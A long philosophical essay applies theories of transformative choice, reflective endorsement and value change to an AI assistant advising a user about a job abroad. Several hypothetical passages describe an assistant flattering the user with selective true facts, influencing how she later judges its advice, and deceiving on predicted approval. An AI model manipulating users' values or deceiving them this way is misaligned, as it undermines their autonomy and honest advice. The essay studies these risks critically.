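Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could learn only by having it. For example, nobody knows how durian, a pungent fruit, tastes until they eat some. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences and goals. Eating durian rarely does that, but becoming a parent, Paul's main example, is transformative in both ways.

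The argument in Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) starts from the standard theory of rational choice. To evaluate an option, a person lists its possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a value, and works out

expected value = sum of (probability × value) over all the outcomes.

She then chooses the option with the highest total. She can do this even when she is uncertain about what will happen. For example, a bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 has an expected value of $2.50.

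But the formula needs a value for every outcome. People deciding whether to have a child usually try to imagine what it would be like, and Paul argues that they can't know this beforehand. So they can't give that outcome a value, however hard they think about it. A decision to stay childless has the same problem if it rests on imagining what having a child would be like, since nobody can show that one life is better than another whose value she doesn't know.

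Even if someone could supply the missing value, personal transformation would add a further difficulty. A man who loves going out may prefer evenings at home once he has a child, so the same outcome can have one value for him when he chooses and another when he lives with it. The theory has no rule for which value he should use.

Paul's solution is that people should instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, whether or not they end up enjoying it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this does not solve the problem, because the only way to discover the taste of durian is to eat it, so the outcomes are the same as before. On Pettigrew's reading, Paul now considers only the novelty of those outcomes, and it is unclear why that is better than considering only, say, their moral value. If Ines asked only whether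 she wanted to find out who she would become abroad, her decision would take no account of her parents.

Other critics think people can estimate, at least roughly, the value of an experience they haven't had. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that we can do this without knowing what the experience is like. In their example, everyone enjoys looking into a mystery box but nobody can describe what is inside, and it would be sensible to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman thinks that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that someone who has learned enough in this way has already had the transformative experience. Whoever is right, Ines would learn something from a fortnight in the new city, and an assistant could reasonably suggest it.

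### Big decisions and aspiration

Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices before Paul did. Her essay *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. She thinks decision theory likewise suits only middle-sized decisions, and she calls making a big one "opting". A person who opts knows that the choice will change who she is and that she can't take it back, and the life she turned down stays on her mind afterwards.

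Ullmann-Margalit's earlier *Opting* contrasts this kind of choice with converting and drifting. A convert changes suddenly, while a drifter reaches a new life by small steps and never faces the decision as a whole. Conversation with an assistant could make drifting easy. Ines might ask about salaries, then flats, then notice periods, and find herself asking for a resignation letter. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies the concept of opting to choices people make with AI. For Ines, it suggests that the assistant should at least point out when her small questions have added up to a major decision.

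Paul and Ullmann-Margalit mostly describe changes of value that follow from a choice, whether or not the person was trying to change. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who work towards new values. A student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, though for now she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She already senses something in the music to love, and she takes her boredom as a sign that she has more to learn. Callard says she acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she only partly grasps. She can rationally pursue a love of music before she can say what it is worth, and if she succeeds, that love will be partly her own achievement.

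An assistant has a reason to help with some changes of value because the user aspires to them. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who takes everything seriously and would like to be a little less serious. He could spend more time with a friend who strikes a better balance, hoping to pick up her outlook. If Ines had long wanted to be bolder about her career, an assistant might play a similar part for her.

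In variant B, however, Ines wasn't trying to become more ambitious, and the flattery required no work from her. An assistant could also create the aspiration by telling her that she has always wanted to be bold. Callard's account most clearly supports helping Ines when she named the aim before the assistant did, or has pursued it outside their conversations.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. The book treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole group.

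For each way things might turn out, she takes the utility, or numerical value, that each self would give it. She multiplies each utility by a weight and adds up the results:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ.

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the successive selves, and the weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Only the selves who would exist in an outcome count towards its score, so the utilities of an Ines who has moved abroad don't affect the score for staying. The present self then uses U in the ordinary expected-value formula.

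Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs. The present self uses her current beliefs, because they already reflect the evidence her earlier selves had. This works well for variant A, where only a belief changed, because once Ines's new belief goes into the calculation, her values from before the conversation favour leaving too.

Pettigrew answers Paul's problem of the unknown value by treating a person's future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she estimates from parents' reports that there is a 30% chance that parenthood would be worth −12 to her, a 60% chance that it would be worth 3 and a 10% chance that it would be worth 10. Its expected value is −0.8, which she can compare with the value of staying childless. Paul thinks that someone who decides this way lets statistics about strangers replace her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that such a person uses the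 statistics as evidence about her own future values.

The method weighs how strongly each self values an option, not just how many selves prefer it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes someone who values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he adopts, he will come to value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, and would be glad he chose it. But if his present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, while staying childless scores 120 because it would leave his values unchanged. An assistant that checked only whether Ines approved at both times would miss a case like this.

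Past selves can count too. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician, and she gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place partly to the work her earlier selves did. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, much as a woman might consider what her late grandmother, who made sacrifices for her education, would have wanted. Parfit's lost wish to be a poet might then still count a little, if he made sacrifices as a boy that later benefited him as a philosopher.

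### Ines's choice in numbers

Suppose that in variant B Ines's selves value the two options as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Ines at eight o'clock | 10 | 2 |
| Ines at nine o'clock | 6 | 8 |
| Ines a year later, on the path she took | 8 | 17 |

The bottom row describes two possible women. One stayed and values her life at home at 8, while the other moved and values her life abroad at 17.

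If all three selves get equal weight, staying scores (10 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 8 and going scores (2 + 8 + 17) / 3 = 9, so Ines should go. If her eight o'clock self instead gets half the weight, perhaps because she has lived by that plan for years, and the other two get a quarter each, staying scores 5 + 1.5 + 2 = 8.5 and going scores 1 + 2 + 4.25 = 7.25. She should then stay, even though nothing about the job or her parents has changed.

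The right choice in Pettigrew's own career example also depends on how much weight each self gets. Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. Conservation work is worth 6 to her past, present and future selves. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves but would be worth 18 to her future self, because the job would teach her to value conformity. She should join the police only if that future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

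One might give Ines's nine o'clock view no weight because the assistant flattered her during the hour. Going abroad still wins, by 9.5 to 9, if her views at eight o'clock and next year count equally. The flattery no longer counts directly, but it still affects the result, because Ines will be happy abroad next year only if it persuades her to go.

In variant C, Ines's wish to resign may not belong in the table. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who always wanted to face death without religion but is terrified on his deathbed and longs for a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is keeping them from guiding him as they normally do. Exhaustion may be doing the same to Ines at eleven o'clock. If so, the assistant should use the values she had before her double shift.

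### Who sets the weights

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short essay that uses emigration as an example, Pettigrew argues that people have a duty to give some weight to the future selves their choices will affect, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices. But these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room", so the person choosing has to decide much of the matter herself.

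Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. With equal weights, the method can reward people for adapting to almost anything. Someone in an oppressive society, for example, might score higher by learning to value the oppression than by reducing it a little. Weighting by closeness counts against this because the self who values oppression is far from the person's present values and so gets less weight.

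Weighting by closeness might also protect Ines from an assistant that makes its own advice come out right by influencing how she later judges it. Suppose the assistant spent the next year assuring her that she had chosen well, and this raised the value of her life abroad from 17 to 24. With the weights that favoured staying, going would then win by 9 to 8.5. Weighting by closeness could cancel the gain, because a self with more extreme values would count for less.

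But closeness depends on who is choosing. At nine o'clock, the assistant has just flattered Ines, and her values are already nearer to those of the woman abroad. She will therefore give that woman more weight than she would have at eight, so the assistant has changed the weights as well as the scores. Pettigrew thinks the present self needn't consult the weights that her other selves would choose. That seems reasonable for someone deciding alone, but here it lets the self whom the assistant has influenced most set the weights.

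It would be worse for the assistant to set the weights. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew responds to a worry Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about relying on people's approval afterwards. He argues that a government may steer someone towards a life-changing choice only if her weighted values favour it both before and after. If she hasn't set any weights, the government needs strong evidence of how she would set them. Without that limit, he argues, the government would be shaping its citizens' goals, an abuse of power comparable to party propaganda in schools.

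Pettigrew suggests that the objection may apply to anyone with very significant power over a person's life. One assistant advising Ines may not have that much power, but a company whose model steered millions of users in the same direction plausibly would. By this test, the assistant should care how Ines would, at eight o'clock, have weighed her future self. Before it has said much about the job, it could ask her how far she wants to be guided by the person she might become.

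Even with agreed weights, the arithmetic works only if one self's 17 is really more than another's 10. Paul doubts that people can make such comparisons across a transformation. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty is how to see them as oneself. Pettigrew proposes a way to put different selves on a common scale, but whether it succeeds is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

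The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the calculation separates the case where Sophie is an introvert from the case where she is an extrovert, adopting scores 0, which is worse than not adopting. As the parent gathers evidence about Sophie, his values shift towards the kind of child he thinks she is. Sometimes he guesses wrong and comes to value traits she doesn't have, which only the finer description takes into account. Pettigrew therefore proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves will care about. For Ines, that includes the concerns of her future self.

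### Whether AI can make the choice rational

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026, *Synthese*) argues that transformative choices won't become rational if an AI helps fill in the table using reports from the many people who have moved abroad. The paper argues that this holds even if the AI has no biases and draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist.

Villiger first doubts whether they exist. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so one person's number can't be compared with another's until something links their scales. Asking people to rate their new lives from 1 to 7 is easier, but Ines can't be sure that a stranger's 6 means what hers would. An AI also can't infer the answer from what people chose, because they didn't know which option was better for them either.

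An AI could also study Ines's own emails and diary. Villiger considers a similar proposal for predicting what incapacitated patients would want, and finds a dilemma. Reports from people like Ines describe living abroad but reflect other people's values, while her diary reveals her own values but not how she would value a life she has never lived. A chatbot that imitated the Ines of next year wouldn't solve this, because it would never have moved abroad. Villiger sees no reason to prefer it to a person who was once in a similar position and moved.

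Finally, Villiger supposes that all the predictions are accurate. Ines would still have to decide how much weight to give her present values relative to her future ones. Predictions can't settle this, because it is a question about how she ought to choose.

The doubts about data seem less serious than this last point. Villiger accepts that rational choices can rest on approximations, and gives the example of someone who considers that about 3% of people are allergic to shellfish before eating some. That figure also comes from strangers. Villiger would reply that values lack the clear scale that probabilities have. But if 900 out of 1,000 people who resembled Ines said, five years after moving, that they wished they had stayed at home, she would be unwise to ignore them just because she couldn't convert their utilities into hers.

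Testimony can still mislead. People who moved abroad may already have been less attached to home. Those who are content may have adapted, as Elster describes, or may love people they would never otherwise have met, as in Harman's cases. Ines may also differ from most people who move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses childbirth to illustrate a related argument by Sarah Moss. If half of all mothers call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who plans to decline one shouldn't put her own chances of finding it miraculous at 50%.

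An AI that could search thousands of accounts might reduce these problems, for example by finding emigrants who had been close to their parents and emigrants who later returned. But it could also mislead Ines with true stories, as it misled her in variant B with true facts about the job.

So testimony can improve the scores, but it can't supply the weights. Villiger concludes that the rational option remains undetermined. Pettigrew thinks the choice can still be rational, because several sets of weights may be permissible and Ines can choose rationally by the one she settles on. They disagree about whether a choice can be rational when rationality doesn't fully determine it, but on either view the assistant can't tell Ines that its calculation has found the one right answer.

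### Whether a conversation can transform someone

In Ines's case, the move abroad is the obvious candidate for a transformative experience. An hour-long conversation with an AI is hardly a new kind of experience, and it can't teach her what living abroad is like, but it might change what she values. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event, such as the arrival of a child, from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing.

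Villiger draws on Chang's work to explain how making a choice can give someone new reasons. Two careers may differ in kind, so that neither is better but they aren't equal either. A person can then commit herself to one of them and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. An AI can help by prompting her to reflect, or by writing something in which she recognises a reason and makes it her own. Villiger thinks that just doing what the AI says wouldn't count as committing herself. Ines could commit herself in this way while sitting at her kitchen table, and so become someone who puts her career first.

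In most cases, one evening's conversation probably only leads towards a transformation that will happen later, if at all. Ines can still turn back until the letter goes out.

Many conversations together might change a user more than one conversation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love can transform people gradually. No single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after decades together a couple may have become people they couldn't have imagined. In a review of Paul's book, the philosopher John Schwenkler suggests that coming to trust someone else's opinion about a transformative experience may itself be transformative. Someone who consulted an assistant every day for a year might come to trust it in this way, and her values might shift so slowly that no single conversation changed them noticeably.

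## The case for serving what the user would endorse on reflection

Pettigrew's method weighs Ines's views at different times just as she holds them. But at eight o'clock she hadn't read the contract properly, and at nine she may be swayed by flattery or short of sleep. Perhaps the assistant should defer to neither view as it stands, and instead serve what she would endorse after suitable reflection.

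Serving what the user would endorse on reflection would let people grow, which serving only their earlier view would not, and it would discount passing moods. It also explains why variant A seemed easy, since Ines would still want the letter after checking the clause and thinking about it for a week. But much depends on what counts as suitable reflection, and philosophers have offered at least three accounts. Depending on the account, the assistant would consider Ines's desires about her own desires, how well her convictions fit together, or what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant.

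### Frankfurt and desires about desires

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt argued that someone is a person because she cares which of her desires move her to act. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one a person acts on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he gives in, he acts on a will he doesn't want to have.

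At eleven at night in variant C, the assistant could ask Ines whether she wants to make this decision out of tiredness. She may well say no, even though she longs to resign, and the assistant can act on that answer without predicting what she will want tomorrow. In variant A, she is content to act on her wish to see more of her parents. In variant B, she may be proud of her new ambition and want to act on it, so Frankfurt's account gives the assistant no reason to hesitate.

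The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and asked why it should outrank the others. Ines might want to be bold only because a friend teased her for being timid. Frankfurt thought a person could end the regress of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one desire, but an hour of flattery can also lead someone to make that commitment.

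### Reflective equilibrium in one person's life

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls tested general principles against particular judgments, such as the judgment that racial discrimination is unjust. He revised whichever seemed less secure until the two fitted together, and he called the result reflective equilibrium. Rawls developed the method to think about society, but a person can also use it to think about her own life.

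Suppose Ines believes that family comes before career, and also that she would be foolish to turn this job down. These beliefs conflict, so she has to revise at least one. She might decide that family comes first only when someone needs her, or that the job is less attractive than it seemed. She might remember a friend who moved away and realise that she never thought less of him for it. Any belief can be revised, whether she held it first or last, so the method favours neither the view she held at eight o'clock nor the one she held at nine.

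In variant A, Ines hardly needs to adjust anything. In B, her new ambition would have to fit with everything else she thinks, and being proud of it wouldn't be enough. In C, reflection might lead her not only to drop the wish to resign but also to conclude that she needs fewer double shifts, which she didn't think at either time. But beliefs can fit together and still be incomplete. If nobody tells her about the rents abroad, she can reach a stable equilibrium without taking them into account.

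### Ideal advisers

Norlin (1995) summarises ideal-adviser theories as holding that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she could understand and vividly imagine her circumstances and the different lives open to her.

In Peter Railton's version, what is good for a person depends on what this adviser would want for the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, examines Railton's formula that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. For example, a fully informed Ines would have no use for a guidebook to the foreign city, but she would want the actual Ines to read one. David Lewis, in 1989, combined a similar idea with second-order desires. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed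 to value it once we were as fully acquainted with it as imagination allows.

In variant B, the adviser knows the rents, the journey, how hard it would be to get the old post back, and what a wet Sunday abroad feels like. She might still want Ines to go, but the flattery wouldn't sway her. In C, she would want Ines to go to bed, because Ines is tired. Even in A, what she would want isn't quite settled, because she might know that the firm rarely honours the clause. Developers who collect ratings after people have seen how things turned out give their raters a small part of the adviser's knowledge.

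### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, brought this idea into AI alignment with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In the paper's opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would have asked for B if he had known. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes for him, hand him B, or quietly move the diamond into A. Any of these could get him the diamond, but only the first two leave the choice with him.

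Yudkowsky had in mind a future superintelligence acting for everyone. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up together for longer, and it would act where those wishes agree. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says the aim is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", borrowing the term "reflective equilibrium" from Rawls.

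Yudkowsky also suggests three measures of how far to trust a prediction about anyone's volition. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Ines's wish in variant A is a short distance away, because she agrees as soon as she sees the clause. In Yudkowsky's example of a medium distance, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred would need a lot of persuading to see why.

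Uncertainty about what people would endorse on reflection should weaken the case for promoting something much more than the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying it. Similarly, a shaky prediction that Ines will regret resigning is enough for the assistant to suggest waiting a night, but an equally shaky prediction that she would flourish abroad isn't enough for it to push her to go.

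Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should stop extrapolating what the friend wants at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't think the same reasoning justifies a genie in granting Fred a deadly wish after he ignores its warnings. An assistant helping with a resignation letter is surely closer to the friend's position than to the genie's.

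### Several places where reflection could end

Yudkowsky accepts that the process might settle into different self-consistent results depending on how it starts. The same could happen to one person. Ines may see the job as a temptation if she spends a weekend with her parents before visiting the city, but see her old plan as timid if she visits the city first. Her convictions could be consistent with one another in either case, and whoever chose the order would have helped choose the result.

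Learning can also change what someone cares about instead of revealing it. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells switch on and off. The scientist wonders whether a huge random board could end up with every cell off. Enough education might turn the hunter into the scientist, but it is hard to believe that the hunter wanted to know about the board all along.

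*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humans have a hidden goal that AI must help us discover. It argues that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture. Cultures differ on what a daughter owes her parents. If an assistant tried to predict what Ines would think after setting aside her whole upbringing, the views it described might not be hers or anyone else's.

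Defenders can answer that the assistant should serve whatever the possible end points of reflection share. Whether Ines would end up going or staying, she would almost certainly want to have heard about the rents and slept before deciding. The assistant can tell her about the rents and suggest she sleep on it without knowing where her reflection would lead. Where the end points differ, Yudkowsky would leave the options open and wait for people to decide, which here means leaving the choice to Ines.

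### Rosati and Sobel on comparing whole lives

Ideal-adviser theories also require the adviser to know and compare all the lives a person might lead, and in the mid-1990s Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubted that one person could do this. Knowing a life from the inside may require the personality that goes with it. A woman who has spent twenty years abroad may no longer be able to see her home town as someone who never left sees it. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, her memories of earlier lives affect how she experiences later ones, but if she forgets each life before starting the next, she has nothing to compare.

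Ines has only two lives to compare, and a defender may settle for a better-informed self instead of a fully informed one. That seems reasonable, but learning more facts doesn't always bring a person closer to the view she would hold if she knew them all. In variant B, Ines knew more true things about the job at nine than at eight, but the selection of facts misled her.

Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. Norlin reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* makes a similar point, that we shouldn't judge a life by ends completely alien to the person living it. If Ines had lived a thousand lives, she might find closeness to one's parents quaint, and it isn't clear why the actual Ines should defer to that version of herself. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*,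 Beaulieu describes Rosati's further worry that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideal of who to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are among her motives, so if Ines had long wished to be bolder, the adviser would have to take that wish into account.

Shemmer's reply is more useful to an assistant. The adviser can't want Ines to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, so she must be able to acquire the desire rationally. That limits the adviser to what it could reliably convey to her. The theory becomes less ambitious, but an assistant could follow the resulting rule of relying only on reasons that it can explain to Ines and that she can check.

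### Manipulation that survives reflection

Suppose the assistant flatters Ines every day for a year. She comes to want success, to be glad that she wants it, and to regard her doubts as cowardice. She approves of her new desire at every level, so Frankfurt's account gives no reason to object to it. Frankfurt accepted a similar result about moral responsibility, holding that if someone identifies with her desires, it doesn't matter how she acquired them. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, because thorough manipulation would change her principles and judgments together.

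Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement formally, but their definition has the same gap. It measures how dissatisfied a person is with what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with. The score is bad if she would then prefer another course that was readily available. If Ines had been fully manipulated, she would score perfectly. Kanwal and Tran therefore make endorsement one constraint among several, and want other constraints to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded.

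An ideal adviser seems better placed, since she would know how the flattery had worked. The assistant can imitate her by telling Ines what it did and asking whether she still endorses her ambition. Many people would recoil, but some would say they had needed a push, and a thoroughly manipulated person might say so most warmly. A musician might, with good reason, say the same about a demanding teacher, and the two endorsements would sound alike. One could instead ask what Ines would have endorsed if she had reflected before the year began, but that privileges her earlier self, which this position was meant to avoid.

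### An AI that predicts the reflective view

If Ines hasn't reflected, an assistant that serves her reflective view has to predict it. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. In political theory, a delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes for what seems best for them. They generated biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they scored how well the person would fare over different periods after a yes or a no, and the higher weighted total decided the vote.

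On contested questions such as immigration and universal healthcare, models acting as trustees that gave most weight to the long term chose their own default answer more often than they did as delegates. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's went from 57% to 72%. Across the models, agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. But the models' defaults already matched that view, so a shift towards the default could explain both results.

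The models were older, and the voters were invented, so nobody can know what they would have concluded on reflection. Long-term welfare also isn't quite the same as reflective endorsement. Still, there is a clear risk for Ines. If training has left a model slightly inclined to favour ambition over family, it may predict that she would do the same on reflection, and the prediction wouldn't show whether that preference came from her or from the model's training.

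A standard of predicted approval might even permit deception. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a system following coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. The paper proposes a floor of requirements, including honesty and accuracy, that no extrapolated wish can override. An assistant that exaggerated the joys of working abroad because it predicted Ines would thank it later would violate those requirements, however accurate its prediction.

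Some researchers would leave more of this to the user. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want companies to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply, and that avoids paternalism. If Ines switched it on, she would be inviting unwelcome remarks about the rents, but she wouldn't be telling the assistant what she would conclude. *Compass* (2026), which is about social media feeds, treats reflective preferences as emerging while people keep considering their goals, and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses guided dialogue to help people form them. If preferences do form this way, Ines may have no finished reflective view at nine o'clock for the assistant to predict.

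### When each self endorses its own choice

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", can also fail to give a single answer. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) finds the standard easy to apply when people already know what they want. For example, Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor's text messages help him do what he means to do. The standard is harder to apply to Mary, who would prefer whichever of two health plans she was automatically enrolled in, whether the cheap one with limited cover or the expensive one with fuller cover. It excludes any plan she would dislike afterwards, but it doesn't determine which of these two is better for her. Sunstein thinks choosing between them requires some direct judgement about welfare, perhaps guided by what informed people pick when they have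 to choose for themselves.

*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) addresses the same problem for transformative experiences. The standard treats people's own judgments as authoritative, but it gives no single answer when they might be happy with either choice. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell her it's the best thing ever. Their agreement is less persuasive because they are all judging as vampires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about parents deciding whether to give their deaf child a cochlear implant. If the adult who grew up deaf and the adult who grew up hearing can't put a value on the life they didn't have, neither can claim that the other choice would have been better.

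Ines may be in the same position. Whether she moves or stays, she may endorse her choice after long and honest reflection. Paul and Sunstein think welfare criteria might settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether anyone can measure the goods involved on one scale. An assistant could compare her likely health, income and friendships in the two lives. But it would then be deciding by a theory of what makes a life go well instead of by her endorsement.

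### Requiring both selves to approve

A stricter test would let the assistant help with a change only if the user would approve of it both before and after the conversation. This has one clear advantage over relying on later approval alone, since flattery during the conversation can't affect what the user would have approved of beforehand.

How much the test forbids depends on what the earlier self knows. If the assistant considers only what Ines knew at the time, she rejects the move even in variant A, because she hadn't noticed the clause. It makes more sense to consider what she would have said if she had seen the clause, and then A passes. The letter in B fails if she would have chosen to stay after hearing both sides at eight o'clock. The letter in C also fails, because she has learned nothing that would have changed her plan.

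The test would also forbid changes that people are right to welcome. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings change his mind. Afterwards, he can't imagine why anyone does it. If the earlier Jonathan knew the risks and cared more about his calls, he could veto the warnings. A young nobleman who despised the peasants could veto his own conversion to socialism. The test would still allow the change in the student who wants to love classical music, because she approves of it beforehand.

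Refusing to help isn't neutral either. At nine o'clock Ines disapproves of staying, so a test applied to every outcome would forbid letting the offer lapse as well as accepting it. In practice such a test defaults to doing nothing, which serves her eight o'clock view if the firm wants an answer by Friday. Kanwal and Tran expect a formal rule that requires all of a person's selves to agree to default to doing nothing too.

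The test is more plausible as a limit on what the assistant tries to change in Ines. She may decide to resign for reasons she would have disliked earlier, and the assistant can still write the letter. But it shouldn't try to shift her values unless she would have agreed to that beforehand and would still agree afterwards. It could give Jonathan an honest account of the risks. In variant B, it would have had to avoid the flattery from the start, because someone who asks to talk through an offer hasn't agreed to hear only one side of it.

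## The case for judging how the change came about

If a year of daily flattery left Ines approving of her new ambition, the problem would be how she came to hold it. According to the fifth answer, the assistant should therefore look at how her view changed. If the change was legitimate, her later view has authority. Otherwise, her earlier view keeps its authority.

### Ammann's Value Change Problem

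*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues that anyone who aligns AI systems must stop those systems both from changing people's values illegitimately and from blocking legitimate changes. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change.

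Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, defends the first premise by pointing out that people have limited minds and live in an open-ended world. They keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they can't have had values covering all of them from the start. They may replace a value, as when someone gives up meat after changing her mind about the moral status of animals. They may add a value, such as compassion, to one they have long held, such as courage. Or they may refine a value, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people.

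One objection is that only shallow values change, while deeper ones stay fixed. For example, someone who likes chocolates wants the yellow box until she learns it is empty. Ammann replies that we can explain away any change by inventing a deeper value, such as pleasure, but the explanation then predicts nothing. If Garry learned to love poetry because he seeks pleasure, we still can't predict whether he will also take to jazz. The objection fits variant A well, since Ines wanted time with her parents throughout. In variant B, we could say she always wanted a good life, but that would hide the change we need to judge.

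The series supports the second premise with examples of people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and slowly comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why only Elsa's case seems troubling.

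Ammann's tentative explanation is self-determination, the degree to which the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then undermined her ability to direct what followed. In a harder case, a video platform recommends jazz clips to Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, and the platform serves its owner's commercial interests, but the platform interferes with Finley's choices far less than the cult does with Elsa's. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

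In variant A, Ines resembles Daniel because she checks the clause and works out what it means for her. In variant B, she is closer to Finley. She can close the chat whenever she likes, but she has less reason to because she doesn't know about the rents. In variant C, being able to stop also does little for her because she is too tired to see why she should. Self-determination seems to require some relevant knowledge and a reasonably clear head, as well as the ability to stop.

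Ammann links the risk of causing illegitimate change to performative power, a firm's ability to use an algorithmic system to change how a population behaves. A system that predicts what people want can improve its predictions by learning about them or by making them more predictable. For example, an assistant could get better at choosing someone's dinner by narrowing their tastes until they always wanted a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it, but it isn't inevitable, since a recommender that optimizes only for the next click may make people less predictable.

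The risk of preventing legitimate change comes from what the philosopher Nguyen calls value collapse. When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they tend to notice what the measure captures and overlook the rest. A student who judges herself by her grades may lose sight of curiosity, and then fail to notice that the grades leave it out. An assistant that had recorded Ines's priority as "family comes first" might never mention jobs abroad, and she would lose the chance to reconsider. So judging the process doesn't always favour leaving people as they are.

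### Historical accounts of autonomy

Philosophers have long debated whether a person's past affects her autonomy, or self-government. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) describes psychological twins, two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while a neurologist implanted them in the other against her will. Most people want to say that only the first holds her values autonomously. The twins' present minds are the same, so they can differ in autonomy only if it depends partly on how each came to be as she is, as it does in historical accounts of autonomy.

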